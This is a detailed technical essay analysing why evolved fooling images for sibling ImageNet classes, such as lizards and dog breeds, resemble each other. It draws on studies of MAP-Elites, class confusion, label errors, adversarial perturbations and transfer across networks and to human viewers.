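Gupta and colleagues also report the share of target classes for which each search fooled the network. For CPPNs on AlexNet at the original budget it was 93.44%, so the search failed for about 66 classes. Even if all the failures were in the dog and cat band, the search would have succeeded for about half of that band's 130 classes. But success doesn't require high confidence, since a breed could have the highest score with 20% while related breeds share most of the rest. The shorter direct run fooled AlexNet for 65.40% of classes, although half of all classes scored below 26%.

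SPOOF's images also score low for many classes on AlexNet. Half the classes score above 96.85%, but the mean is 75.42%, so the other half must average a little over 50%. Gupta and colleagues do not name the low-scoring classes.

The longer CPPN run on AlexNet partly supports the search explanation. With 25 times as many images per class, the mean score rose from 76.74% to 91.43%, closing about 63% of the gap to 100%. The network and its training data had not changed, so most of that gap came from too little search. If dogs and cats were among the classes that improved, too little search also explains much of their low band.

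## Repeated runs of evolution and the shared ancestry of images

Repeated runs of evolution give better evidence about why the champion images for several classes look alike than confidence scores do, because an image in one run cannot descend from an image in another. A confidence score only measures how well a search did for a class. In the figure by Nguyen and colleagues, the design shared by the lizard classes and the design shared by the toy dog classes both differ between the two runs.

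"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" infers that AlexNet has learned several discriminative features for each class, so there are many ways to fool it. The paper also proposes evolving CPPN images to visualise what a network has learned, and takes the variety between runs as a sign of how varied a class's features are.

Comparing the champions in pairs helps to separate two possible causes of the resemblance.

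| Pair of champions | Possible cause of a resemblance | What the figure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Two lizards, same run | Class overlap or shared ancestry | Alike |
| A lizard and a toy dog, same run | Shared ancestry | Different |
| Two lizards, different runs | Class overlap | Different |

Neither cause was enough by itself to make two champions look alike, which fits the idea that the two work together.

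The evidence for this is weak. Five runs make ten possible pairs, and the figure shows only one. Nguyen and colleagues also chose which classes to display, which matters if a run contains only a few designs. Suppose each class received one of five equally common designs at random. Three particular lizards would then have a 1 in 25 chance of sharing a design in one run, and a 1 in 625 chance of doing so in both of two runs. The 11 lizards make 165 trios, so we would expect 0.26 trios to match in both runs. Someone looking through the images could easily find a matching trio even if lizards had nothing in common.

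With 50 designs instead of five, the expected number falls to about 0.00003, which makes luck an implausible explanation. Nguyen and colleagues call the diversity of their images tremendous, which suggests that there are many designs. But they don't count the designs, and they chose the images in their main display to show that diversity.

Two pictures that look different may also share a discriminative feature. Both lizard designs could include a patch of texture that AlexNet associates with lizards, while the rest of each picture has no effect on the score. Covering parts of each image and recording how the score changes would show which parts affect it. Comparing AlexNet's feature vectors for the two images would also help show whether they share a feature. Pixel distance would be a poor measure of similarity, because moving a pattern of black and white stripes by one stripe changes every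 pixel but leaves the design the same.

AlexNet can probably be fooled in more than one way for each class. The difference between its scores for two lizard classes depends on a single weighted sum of the feature vector, and many different feature vectors give the same sum.

### How one design could spread through an archive

Suppose that early in a run, the best image for one lizard class scores 2% and happens to have stripes. Its mutated copies mostly have stripes too. The best images for the other lizards also have very low scores at this stage, so a striped copy can replace them even if its own score is low.

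MAP-Elites chooses parents at random from the archive, so a design that holds three classes reproduces three times as often as a design that holds one. The original budget was about 2,000 images per class, so a striped design that held three lizard classes throughout would have about 6,000 offspring and more chances to spread.

Other designs are then less likely to become champions. Once the striped champion for a lizard scores 60%, a spotted image must beat 60% the first time it competes for that class, whereas a striped copy only has to improve slightly on its parent. Mouret and Clune describe the general problem that a search that makes random changes to good solutions gets stuck when the way to a better one leads through worse ones. If the first image to score 2% in another run has spots, spotted designs spread instead and keep striped ones out.

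Shared descent alone doesn't explain why the design spreads to other lizards and not to a teapot. Nguyen and colleagues assume this pattern without explaining it when they write that shared descent leads evolution to produce similar images for closely related categories.

### Where the offspring of a champion end up

The best evidence on lineages comes from the Innovation Engine, a follow-up by Nguyen and colleagues. It used the same kind of search, with CPPNs, MAP-Elites and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but aimed to evolve recognisable pictures. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), a paper about evolving training environments together with agents that solve them, reports that the Innovation Engine's path to a high score in one class often went through other, seemingly unrelated classes.

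Jónsson and colleagues cite a goal-switching rate of 17.9% for images. If each new champion independently has that chance of coming from another class, then a champion with ten steps of ancestry has an 86% chance of at least one switch. Champions for unrelated classes, and not only for sibling classes, must therefore often share an ancestor. The lizards and the dogs still look different, so distant common ancestry evidently isn't enough for a visible resemblance. To look alike, the three lizards would need a recent common ancestor, or selection that kept the inherited design in all three lines.

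*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) gives direct evidence that offspring tend to take over related goals. Its algorithm, MOVE, is a variant of MAP-Elites in which each cell of the archive has several objectives. Two cells can share some objectives, roughly as two lizard classes can respond to some of the same features. When a champion's offspring survived, the cell it took over shared more objectives with the parent's cell than two random cells would.

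With five objectives per cell, 97.40% of replacements put the offspring in a different cell from its parent, compared with 47.43% with one objective per cell. In the five-objective case, the ancestors of a final solution had occupied 48.67 cells on average, almost half the map. The comparison between the two percentages overstates the effect of shared objectives if the maps differed in size, because a larger map has more cells to jump to. The tendency of offspring to land in cells with shared objectives is better evidence because it was compared with random pairs of cells.

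The five-objective maps also contained only about 31 unique solutions on average, so one solution often held several cells. Softmax prevents a fooling image from holding several classes with high scores, but early in a run, a single image that scores 9% for each of three lizards can be the champion for all three. Any differences that later evolved between those champions would start from the same picture.

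Lehman and colleagues added broader categories, such as "dog", to their archive of 3D objects, which gave related classes something close to a deliberate common ancestor. Over ten runs of 70,000 scored objects each, this addition alone raised average confidence compared with the plain algorithm, but they don't report how much of the gain went to dog breeds. In a longer run of 2.5 million objects that included the broader categories, evolution for single breeds still often stalled, so a good general ancestor doesn't guarantee that its descendants will develop into distinct breeds.

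Goal switching may also change the effects of mutation. *AI-GAs* (2019) reports that it led to more compact and adaptable CPPNs in the Innovation Engine. The proposed reason is that when selection repeatedly pushes a genome in certain directions, the genome can reorganise so that mutations move it in those directions more easily. A lineage that has moved between several lizard classes might therefore get better at producing new lizard images while keeping its overall layout. The lizard case is speculation, since nobody has examined those CPPNs.

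### What separate searches would add

Nguyen and colleagues say, without giving evidence, that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results. This is believable if it means only that the search still produced confident fooling images, since SPOOF produced them on AlexNet for most classes without an archive.

The claim is harder to reconcile with *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, which describes the Innovation Engine's detours through unrelated classes as necessary for reaching some other classes. Perhaps detours matter for recognisable pictures and for a minority of difficult classes, while most fooling images are easy enough to find directly.

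If separate searches for the agama and the whiptail produced different-looking images, that might suggest that shared ancestry had caused the resemblance, but it wouldn't show that the classes don't overlap. Two runs for the same lizard already give different designs, so you would expect different images even if the agama and the whiptail were one class under two names.

A resemblance would be more informative, because separate searches cannot copy images from each other. It would still need a control, because CPPNs favour simple regular patterns and might produce stripes for any class, not just the agama and the whiptail. If an unrelated class such as the teapot also gets stripes, the resemblance is due to the encoding.

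The comparison therefore needs many searches and a measure of distance between images. If lizard classes overlap, an agama image and a whiptail image from separate searches should be closer on average than an agama image and a teapot image. The distance between two agama images from separate searches would show how close the agama and whiptail images could reasonably get.

The existing images would be enough for a first attempt, since champions from different runs have no common ancestor. The ten runs that the pytorch-ood library links to should contain 4,950 pairs of champions from different runs and for different lizard classes. Those pairs aren't independent, but they would be much better evidence than two rows of images judged by eye.

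### Fifty runs on handwritten digits

The same comparison gives a different result for digits. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved CPPN images for LeNet, a small network trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* shows the 500 champions from 50 independent runs, each with 99.99% confidence for its digit.

Across runs, images for 1 tend to have vertical bars, and images for 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The runs are independent, so common ancestry can't explain these patterns. The encoding can't fully explain them either. It makes bars easy to produce for every digit, so the association between vertical bars and 1 in particular has to come from LeNet.

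The evolved images for 3 and 8 resemble each other repeatedly across runs. If this happened only because one digit's champion took over another digit by chance, the matching pair should vary from run to run, since ten digits make 45 pairs. The same pair keeps matching, so LeNet has probably learned features that 3 and 8 share, as Nguyen and colleagues also suggest. The resemblance is the clearest sign of class overlap in any of their evolved images, although they judged it by eye and don't say in how many of the 50 runs it appears.

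The digit results also give a lower bound on the separation between classes, which is missing for the lizards. An image with 99.99% for 3 can have at most 0.01% for 8, so the logit for 3 is ahead by at least 9.2. In the image of an 8, the logit for 8 is ahead by at least as much. The difference between the two logits therefore changes by at least 18.4 between two images that a person would call similar. The search separated the classes almost completely, even though their overlap was strong enough to show up in run after run.

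The supplement shows fooling images for the digits 9, 6 and 2 from separate runs that converged on a similar design for each digit. These images are a selected sample, because a second, independently trained network also gave each one at least 99% confidence. Images that fool two networks are more likely to contain the most common features. Images that exploit some oddity of LeNet may vary more from run to run.

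LeNet can be fooled by images other than the patterns that recur across runs. With the direct encoding, each run took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. LeNet can label both static and vertical bars as a 1. The bars recur because they are easy for a CPPN to produce, and a search with another encoding finds other images.

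Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit network 14 times, each time adding the latest fooling images to an extra class. New searches still reached a median confidence above 97% in 12 of the 14 rounds. This suggests a large supply of fooling images, but each round used a newly trained network, so the result doesn't strictly show how many ways there are to fool any single network.

The reason the digits converge and the lizards don't is unknown. An MNIST image has only 784 grey values, compared with 196,608 colour values for an ImageNet image, and a digit is a simple shape in a fairly fixed position. A bar in the right place accounts for much of a 1. A lizard can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size and against any background, so AlexNet may rely on many partial cues, and a search can start from any of them. The two experiments differ in the network, the images and the length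 of the runs, so we can't tell from them which difference matters.

### Gradient ascent from different starting noise

Separate runs also produce different images when gradient ascent is used instead of evolution. Gradient ascent calculates how to change each pixel to raise the confidence for a target class, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image with random noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range, about one step on the usual 256-level scale, so two starting images would look the same to a person.

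The finished images for a class nevertheless differed depending on the noise. Each is a local optimum, an image that no small change can improve. Nguyen and colleagues show this variety for two versions of the method. Both shrink pixel values at each step, and the second also blurs the image. No image here descends from another class's champion, so goal switching can't have caused the variety. This supports their view that many different images can fool AlexNet for the same class.

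They compare the gradient images only within each class and don't say whether the images for sibling classes resemble each other. The method would suit that question well, because the starting noise can stand in for a common ancestor. Someone could generate images for three lizard classes from the same noise, then from different noise. If the lizard images look alike only when they share a starting point, most of the resemblance comes from that starting point. If they look more like each other than like a teapot image even from different starts, the overlap between the classes also contributes.

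The change of design between runs may be evidence that the lizard classes overlap, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against overlap. The images for all three lizard classes changed design together. If each design helped to raise all three scores, the classes share at least two useful patterns, which is more overlap than a single shared design would imply.

This depends on the visible design contributing to the score. Biologists use the term hitchhiking for the spread of a neutral trait that is inherited along with a useful one. A layout of stripes could spread through the lizard classes in the same way, while some small detail produces the high score. Replacing the stripes and keeping the detail would test this. If the lizard scores hardly fell, the shared layout would be a result of the images' common ancestry and little evidence of what AlexNet has learned about lizards.

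## Evidence from photographs on class overlap and imperceptible perturbation

Photographs can show whether a classifier's lizard classes overlap. They aren't evolved, so shared ancestry and the CPPN encoding can't affect the result. If a network mixes up lizards in photographs, it has probably learned features that several lizards share, and an evolved pattern could contain those features too. Most of the evidence about changes too small to see also comes from research on photographs, and such changes could be what separates three similar lizard champions.

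### How often classifiers confuse similar classes

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake that a large vision transformer made on about 20,000 of ImageNet's validation photographs. Earlier researchers had listed the acceptable labels for these photographs, and the network's top label was on the list 96.3% of the time. A panel of five people reviewed the other 676 cases and decided that 298 were not clear mistakes, because the network's label was acceptable, the case was unclear or the official label was at fault.

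In 64.0% of the 378 remaining mistakes, the network confused two similar kinds of organism or object, such as two breeds of dog. The two most common pairs, with five cases each, were the American chameleon and the green lizard (two of ImageNet's 11 lizard classes), and the Madagascar cat and the indri (both lemurs). Most other pairs came up once or twice. If the 20,000 photographs cover the classes evenly, about 40 show an American chameleon or a green lizard, so the network confused roughly one in eight of these.

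This network is wrong on only about 2% of the photographs, so it rarely confuses sibling classes. AlexNet makes many more mistakes, but Vasudevan and colleagues don't sort them by type. They cite a finding by Mania and colleagues that a more accurate network's mistakes are typically a subset of a less accurate network's. AlexNet therefore probably confuses the same two lizards and many other pairs.

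In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) tracked these confusions as networks trained, mostly on a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. They drew the mistakes as a graph with one node per class and arrows that were heavier the more often the network mistook one class for another. They then used an algorithm to look for groups of classes that were unusually often confused with each other. Early in training, a few classes made up a large share of the wrong labels. Later, the groups came to match families such as animals or trees, and confusion between groups fell.

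The networks' groupings only loosely match natural families. The networks also treated flatfish and men as similar, perhaps because anglers pose with their catch, and they used seasonal colours to tell tree species apart. A feature that separates two sibling classes may therefore have little to do with the species themselves. Such a feature could make a fooling image score higher for one class than for its sibling, and a person comparing two lizards wouldn't think to check it.

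### How far the labels themselves are ambiguous

Some of this confusion comes from ImageNet's labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each class, then asked crowd workers to confirm that the object was there without showing them alternative labels. A worker who saw a green lizard and was asked whether the photograph showed an American chameleon would have little reason to say no.

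The overall error rates are high, but they mostly reflect problems other than overlap between closely related classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They gave 33.3% of the photographs more than one label, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in earlier efforts. Many of the extra labels name other objects in the scene, such as the keyboard and desk around a computer mouse. The paper doesn't report how many photographs have two sibling labels, so the 33.3% doesn't measure overlap between lizard classes or between dog classes.

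Relabelling is also least reliable for closely related classes. The seven annotators who worked for Volkov and colleagues were not experts on species. Saharan horned vipers and sidewinders look almost identical to non-experts, and the annotators changed one snake's label from the first to the second after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Few photographs can get that much attention. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) showed each doubtful photograph to five raters and, for animals, counted the original label as a sixth vote. The raters still could not tell some similar classes apart.

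Faulty labels explain only a minority of AlexNet's mistakes. Beyer and colleagues found that AlexNet's accuracy rises from 56.36% on the original labels to 62.88% when any of their new labels counts as correct, which still leaves it wrong on about 37% of the photographs. The comparison is a little rough, because they dropped 3,163 photographs that had no label left.

The clearest case of ambiguous siblings is the two domestic cat classes "tiger cat" and "tabby". WordNet defines a tiger cat as having a striped coat and a tabby as having a grey or tawny coat mottled with black, so one animal can fit both. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written class names, on the training photographs for each class. It labelled 57.2% of the "tiger cat" photographs as tabbies, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats, while it labelled 76.4% of the "tabby" photographs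 as tabbies.

These figures suggest why a network trained on the photographs might give both classes low scores. Each class has about 1,300 photographs, so if OpenCLIP's answers are right, about 990 pictures of tabbies are labeled "tabby" and about 740 are labeled "tiger cat". A network that couldn't tell the two sets apart would do best in training by giving every such picture 57% for tabby and 43% for tiger cat, a logit lead of 0.3 for tabby.

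This may partly explain why domestic cats scored low in the evolution experiment despite having few siblings. But the evidence covers only two of the five domestic cat classes, and it comes from photographs. On images very unlike photographs, AlexNet could still score one of these two cats much higher than the other.

Networks can also separate labels that people consider equally correct. Beyer and colleagues calculated how well a classifier would do if it picked at random among the valid labels for each photograph. It would match the official label for 29.9% of the photographs in the class "desktop computer", since most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. An older network, VGG-16, scored 60.0%, and a more recent one scored 71.1%. They conclude that networks learn patterns in how the photographs were labelled. AlexNet may likewise have learned cues from its training data that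 separate two lizard labels but mean nothing to a person. Two champions could then look alike and still differ in those cues.

Vasudevan and colleagues counted 797 validation photographs that are exact copies of training photographs, and every one has a different label from its training copy. Most of these photographs show similar classes, such as two dog breeds, or several objects at once. A ResNet-50 gave the validation label for 26.9% of them, and for 40.2% after retraining without the copies. The pixels of such a picture give no basis for choosing between its two labels, and the network's choice depends on which copy it saw in training.

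### Label changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would give a photograph a label of their choice. For an image x, a classifier f and a target label l, they wanted the change r that solves

minimise the length of r, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r staying within its valid range

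An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised c × |r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is high when the network gives the target label a low probability, and c sets how much the size of the change counts. They tried different values of c and, for each, used an optimiser that relies on the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss.

The method worked on every image they tried, for every network they studied. In one demonstration, it made AlexNet label randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich", though the network had classified the originals correctly. They measured distortion as the square root of the average squared pixel change. Over 64 examples, it averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 steps on the usual 256-level scale.

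Random changes are far less effective. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 made two small networks misclassify every example, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, left accuracy at 51%. Szegedy and colleagues say the misclassified images lie in pockets that random sampling around an example rarely finds. Evolution mutates images at random and doesn't use gradients, so their results on photographs are a poor guide to what evolution could do.

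They also found that some of these images fool networks with other designs or training data. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, is vulnerable too, so depth isn't the cause. Researchers have since worked on attacks, defences and explanations for more than a decade. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent theoretical contribution.

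### The argument from diversity

Nguyen and colleagues take the variety of their champions as evidence that evolution produced discriminative features of each target class. If evolution had relied on invisible changes, it could have adapted one picture to all 1,000 classes. The champions they display to show this variety had an average confidence of 99.12%.

The variety alone is weak evidence that visible features mattered, because the layouts could have persisted only because they accompanied small details that produced the confidence. Recognisable traces of the target, such as the red stitching in the baseball image, are better evidence. The difficulty of finding invisible changes by random mutation also suggests that visible features mattered.

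The argument relies on champions looking different, so it does not apply to the lizards and toy dogs, whose champions look alike within each family. If small changes decided the label, one would expect three similar pictures to get three different confident labels, as happens here. The variety across the whole archive would be the same whether or not small changes decided these labels.

However, the difference that decides the label may be visible. Two lizard champions might differ by ten times the distortion Szegedy and colleagues needed and still look like versions of one design.

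### Where attacks land when they miss their target

Experiments that perturb a photograph and record which wrong label it gets bear on both explanations. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, started with 19,025 validation photographs that seven networks, including AlexNet, all classified correctly. They used two standard attacks to perturb each photograph until it fooled one network, then looked at the wrong labels that other networks gave it. This produced 289,244 successful cases.

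In 71% of these cases, the wrong label was already among the network's top five for the original photograph. (The paper also gives a count of 215,717 such cases, which would be 75%.) The wrong label was often closely related to the original one. The table compares how often the wrong label stayed within the original label's group with how often it would if it were chosen at random from the other 999 classes.

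| Group of the original photograph | Classes in group | Wrong label in same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and their wild relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Domestic and wild cats | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Lizards | 11 | 43.5% | 1.0% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Dogs have the highest share, but they also have the most classes. The share for lizards is about 43 times what chance would give, compared with 6.5 times for dogs. Mechanisms barely exceed chance, so a common parent in WordNet doesn't guarantee that networks treat two classes as similar. The two attacks gave similar results for lizards, 42.1% and 45.5%.

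These perturbations may have been visible. One attack could change each pixel value by up to 38 out of 255, far more than the average distortion in the ostrich examples, although it stopped once it succeeded. The new label also comes from a second network, where a perturbation built for the first may act partly as noise. The altered photograph of an agama still shows an agama, so when the perturbation suppresses that label, the network is likely to choose another lizard, even if the perturbation contains no lizard features.

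*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) treats misclassification into a closely related class as a problem for attackers. It sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 broad groups and prevents the attack from choosing a new label from the same group as the original.

MAP-Elites is more like these experiments than the ostrich experiment, because it doesn't aim a mutated copy at a particular class. If altered lizard champions tend to be classified as other kinds of lizard, as altered lizard photographs are, that would help explain how one design spreads among the lizard classes. The parallel is incomplete because a copy can become the champion of a class that is not its top label.

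### Small changes that carry real features

An imperceptible change can consist of class features, so the two explanations can both be true of the same pair of images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They slightly perturbed training photographs from CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes, so that a network gave each one a different label. They then trained a new network on the perturbed photographs with those wrong labels, so a slightly altered picture of a dog might be labeled a cat.

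Nearly every label in this training set looks wrong to a person. Yet when the target labels were random, the new network classified about 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would have misclassified the test photographs. Accuracy was still about 44%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the right class in real photographs.

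For the lizards, this means that a hidden detail that turns an agama champion into a whiptail champion could be a genuine whiptail feature. Class overlap (which classes respond to a feature) is separate from imperceptibility (whether a person can see it), so a feature the lizards share could be invisible, and the detail that separates two lizards could be visible.

The experiment doesn't test closely related classes directly, because CIFAR-10 has no breeds or species and Ilyas and colleagues merged related ImageNet classes into a few broad groups. They also calculated their perturbations with gradients, so the result doesn't show that random CPPN mutations would find the same features.

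### Tests on the evolved images

Nguyen and colleagues report no direct test of whether visible content or small details separate the champions for sibling classes. Averaging over ten crops doesn't answer this, because a small detail repeated across the image could still affect the average. Four further tests would need only AlexNet and the existing champions.

Each champion could be tested for class overlap by checking its scores for closely related classes. AlexNet's 1,000 outputs for the agama champion already include a score for each of the other ten lizards. Logits would be more useful than confidences, which have to add up to 1. If the ten lizards are no more closely related to the image than other classes are, their average rank among the 999 classes other than agama should be about 500. If the classes overlap, the lizards should rank much higher. A teapot champion would serve as a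 control, in case AlexNet gives lizards high logits for CPPN images in general. The test can't separate overlap from ancestry, because a champion recently descended from another lizard's champion could still have a high score for that lizard.

The distortion measure that Szegedy and colleagues used on the altered images their network labelled as ostriches could also measure the distance between the agama and whiptail champions. A distance of about 0.0065 would mean that an invisible difference separates the labels. A distance of 0.1 would be harder to interpret, because only part of the difference might matter. Someone could then calculate the smallest perturbation that makes the network confidently label the agama champion a whiptail, and compare its size with the actual distance between the champions. They could also calculate the smallest perturbation that makes the network label it a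 teapot. If the agama and whiptail classes overlap, the whiptail perturbation should usually be smaller.

Blurring or compressing the images would remove fine detail and leave the broad layout, so the label that remains would show what the layout contributes. If AlexNet still confidently labels a blurred agama champion as an agama, fine detail isn't needed. If the label changes to a different lizard, the layout suits lizards generally and the detail picks out the agama. If it changes to something unrelated, the original label probably depended mostly on the detail. AlexNet may lose confidence on any blurred picture, so photographs of agamas should be blurred the same way for comparison. Several strengths of blur would be better than one, since a CPPN can draw both fine and coarse patterns.

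**Moving the difference to a third image.** Subtracting the agama champion from the whiptail champion, pixel by pixel, gives a difference that can be added to other pictures, such as the champion for a third lizard, a photograph of an agama or a plain grey square. If the whiptail's logit rises relative to the agama's on all of them, the difference contains a whiptail feature that works without the original design. If it rises only on the agama champion, the effect depends on that image. Adding random noise of the same size would be the control. The test works best when the champions line up closely. If one is a shifted version of the other, the difference contains a double outline of the whole design, so the test would cover the design as well as the detail.

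## The same images shown to other networks and to people

Showing a fooling image to another network or a person helps to find out what its label depends on. If the agama and whiptail champions differ in a tiny detail that only one particular AlexNet responds to, other viewers would match AlexNet's labels no more often than by chance. If visible content makes one image an agama and the other a whiptail, other viewers should mostly choose the same labels as AlexNet.

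Agreement between two networks doesn't prove that visible content decided the label, because networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same features, including some that people can't see. What a disagreement means depends on the second network's label. A network that labels the agama image a whiptail has still responded to lizard features and differs only about the species, while one that labels it a teapot has responded to something other than lizard features.

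### A second AlexNet

Nguyen and colleagues trained two AlexNets on the same photographs from different random starting weights. They evolved 1,000 CPPN images on each network and tested them on the other. They did the same with two digit networks, using 300 images from each. The table gives the results in each direction, from *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*.

| Result | AlexNets | Digit networks |
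|---|---|---|
| Same top label from both networks | 62.8%, 65.9% | 43.3%, 48.7% |
| Same top label, and both at least 99% confident | 5.0%, 7.2% | 27.3%, 27.3% |
| Original network more confident, among images with the same label | 95.1%, 98.0% | 88.5%, 95.9% |

On average, the two AlexNets gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images. Labels picked at random from 1,000 would match on 0.1% of them, so most of these labels don't depend on random differences in how one network was trained.

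Both networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for an average of 6.1%, but the supplement is inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. Its text presents the figure as a share of the images with matching labels, while the table's caption counts all images. Only the caption fits the numbers. In one direction, the digit networks agreed on 130 of 300 images. No whole number out of 130 rounds to 27.3% (35 gives 26.9% and 36 gives 27.7%), but 82 out of 300 does. The AlexNet figures work out the same way. The 6.1% is therefore 122 of all 2,000 images, or about 9.5% of the 1,287 with matching labels. (The text also puts the threshold at 99.99%, where the table has 99%.)

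The figure is low, but many of the images may not have reached 99% even on the network they evolved on. The median champion in the main experiment scored 88%. If these images scored similarly, fewer than half could have passed the test, and more than 12% of that group passed. A match also doesn't require high confidence, so an agama image that scores 40% for agama on the second network can still count.

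Where the labels matched, the original network was more confident than the other in 96.6% of cases. Selection alone would produce some of this gap, because the search kept the images that scored highest on the original network, and such images usually score a little lower on another network. Still, if the images contained only features that both networks weigh equally, each network would be more confident about half the time. Nearly every image must therefore be tuned to its own network to some degree. The percentage doesn't measure how much, since 99.9% against 99.8% counts the same as 99% against 30%.

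Little can be inferred about lizards and dogs from the overall match rate. They make up 129 of the 1,000 classes, and the two AlexNets disagreed on 341 images in one direction and 372 in the other, so every lizard and dog image could be among the disagreements. Nguyen and colleagues don't break the matches down by class or say whether the second network's label, when it differed, was closely related to the first.

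The digit networks agreed less often than the AlexNets, even though guessing among ten labels would produce 10% agreement. When they did agree, both networks gave the label at least 99% confidence in 59% of cases.

### GoogLeNet and the ensemble of three

Agreement dropped sharply when the two networks had different designs. AlexNet gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. GoogLeNet classifies photographs more accurately, with a wrong top label for 31.3% of them against AlexNet's 42.6%, so poor accuracy is unlikely to explain why its labels differed.

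The pictures shown to GoogLeNet were as visible as those shown to a second AlexNet, so the drop from about 64% to about 19% means that many labels depend on features that AlexNets share and GoogLeNet doesn't use in the same way. These features could still be visible. A patch of scaly texture, for example, might affect one design's output much more than another's.

Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images to fool AlexNet, CaffeNet (a slight variant of AlexNet) and GoogLeNet at once. An image's fitness for a class was the three networks' average confidence in that class. After 4,000 generations, this average had reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Across all classes, the median was 65.2% and the highest was 100%.

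For three networks to average 90% confidence in a label, each must give it at least 70%, even if the other two give it 100%. All three networks therefore give each of those 231 images the same top label. The typical image may have fooled AlexNet and CaffeNet but failed completely on GoogLeNet, since the median is 65.2%, and two networks at 100% and a third at zero would average 66.7%.

Images that fool both AlexNet and GoogLeNet exist for many classes, even though agreement between the two networks was low on images evolved using AlexNet alone. That search did not favour features that GoogLeNet also responds to. When the ensemble search also counted GoogLeNet's score, it found images that worked on both networks for nearly a quarter of the classes.

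The same experiment could provide evidence about sibling classes. If a quirk of one network separates the agama from the whiptail, the ensemble search should rarely reach 90% for any lizard, because three networks are unlikely to share it. At the average rate, two or three of the 11 lizards would be among the 231 classes, along with about 27 of the 118 dogs. The supplement doesn't list the classes. Lizards would be the better test, since dogs already scored low on AlexNet alone.

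### Which label the second network gives instead

The closest later evidence on whether mismatched labels are siblings comes from Ozbulak and colleagues. In their altered photographs, the wrong label stayed within the group for 43.5% of lizards and 84.6% of dogs and their wild relatives. If the same rates held for mismatched fooling images, a second AlexNet would give some lizard label to about 80% of the lizard images and some canine label to about 94% of the dog images. These are probably overestimates, because a fooling image contains no animal.

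Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) distinguished two kinds of transfer in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. An altered photograph can make a second network give some wrong label, or it can make it give the particular wrong label the attacker chose. They took 100 photographs that five ImageNet networks all classified correctly, and altered each one to fool one of the networks. With their main method, the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the photographs, depending on the pair of networks. When they aimed for a chosen label, the other networks almost never gave it.

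The harder of these two tests applies to fooling images, because a match requires both networks to give the same label out of 1,000. The match rate of 17% to 21% between networks of different designs is high compared with the rate for chosen labels in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is loose, because they chose target labels far in meaning from what the photograph showed. The photograph also still contained the original object, which could lead a network away from the target label, while an evolved image has no original object.

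Larger alterations also transferred better. Those that transferred had an average distortion of about 23 on the 256-level brightness scale. Alterations below 2 fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly, and Szegedy and colleagues' ostrich images averaged about 1.7. Invisible details therefore probably don't explain the fooling images that kept their label on a second network, though they could still explain the ones that didn't.

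To make the chosen label carry over to other networks, Liu and colleagues built each altered photograph to fool several networks at once, as in the ensemble search. A large proportion of the photographs then received the chosen label from a network that had not been used to make them.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested images closer to fooling images. He altered photographs and handwritten digits until they were far from the originals, while one network still gave the correct label with nearly 100% confidence. A second network of a different design kept that label for about 97% of the altered digits, 36% of small photographs in ten classes, and 10% of ImageNet photographs. With larger changes, the ImageNet figure fell to zero.

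Borji concludes that transfer falls as the task becomes more complex. The 2014 results don't follow that pattern, since the two digit networks agreed less often than the two AlexNets. The difference may arise because Borji altered real digits, which may keep part of the original stroke, whereas the 2014 images were evolved from scratch.

High scores on several networks don't by themselves show that fooling images transfer from one network to another. Gupta and colleagues, for example, fooled three networks, but they evolved separate images for each.

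### People choosing between labels

People are a stricter test than a second network, because they haven't learned from ImageNet's photographs and labels. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran a series of experiments, each with 200 people recruited online. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the machine's answer. The first experiments used 48 CPPN images evolved on AlexNet.

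In the first experiment, people saw each image with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and favoured it for 45 of the 48 images (94%). In the second experiment, the alternative was AlexNet's own second choice, such as pretzel for a round golden blob that AlexNet labels a bagel. People favoured AlexNet's first choice for 71% of the images, down from 94%.

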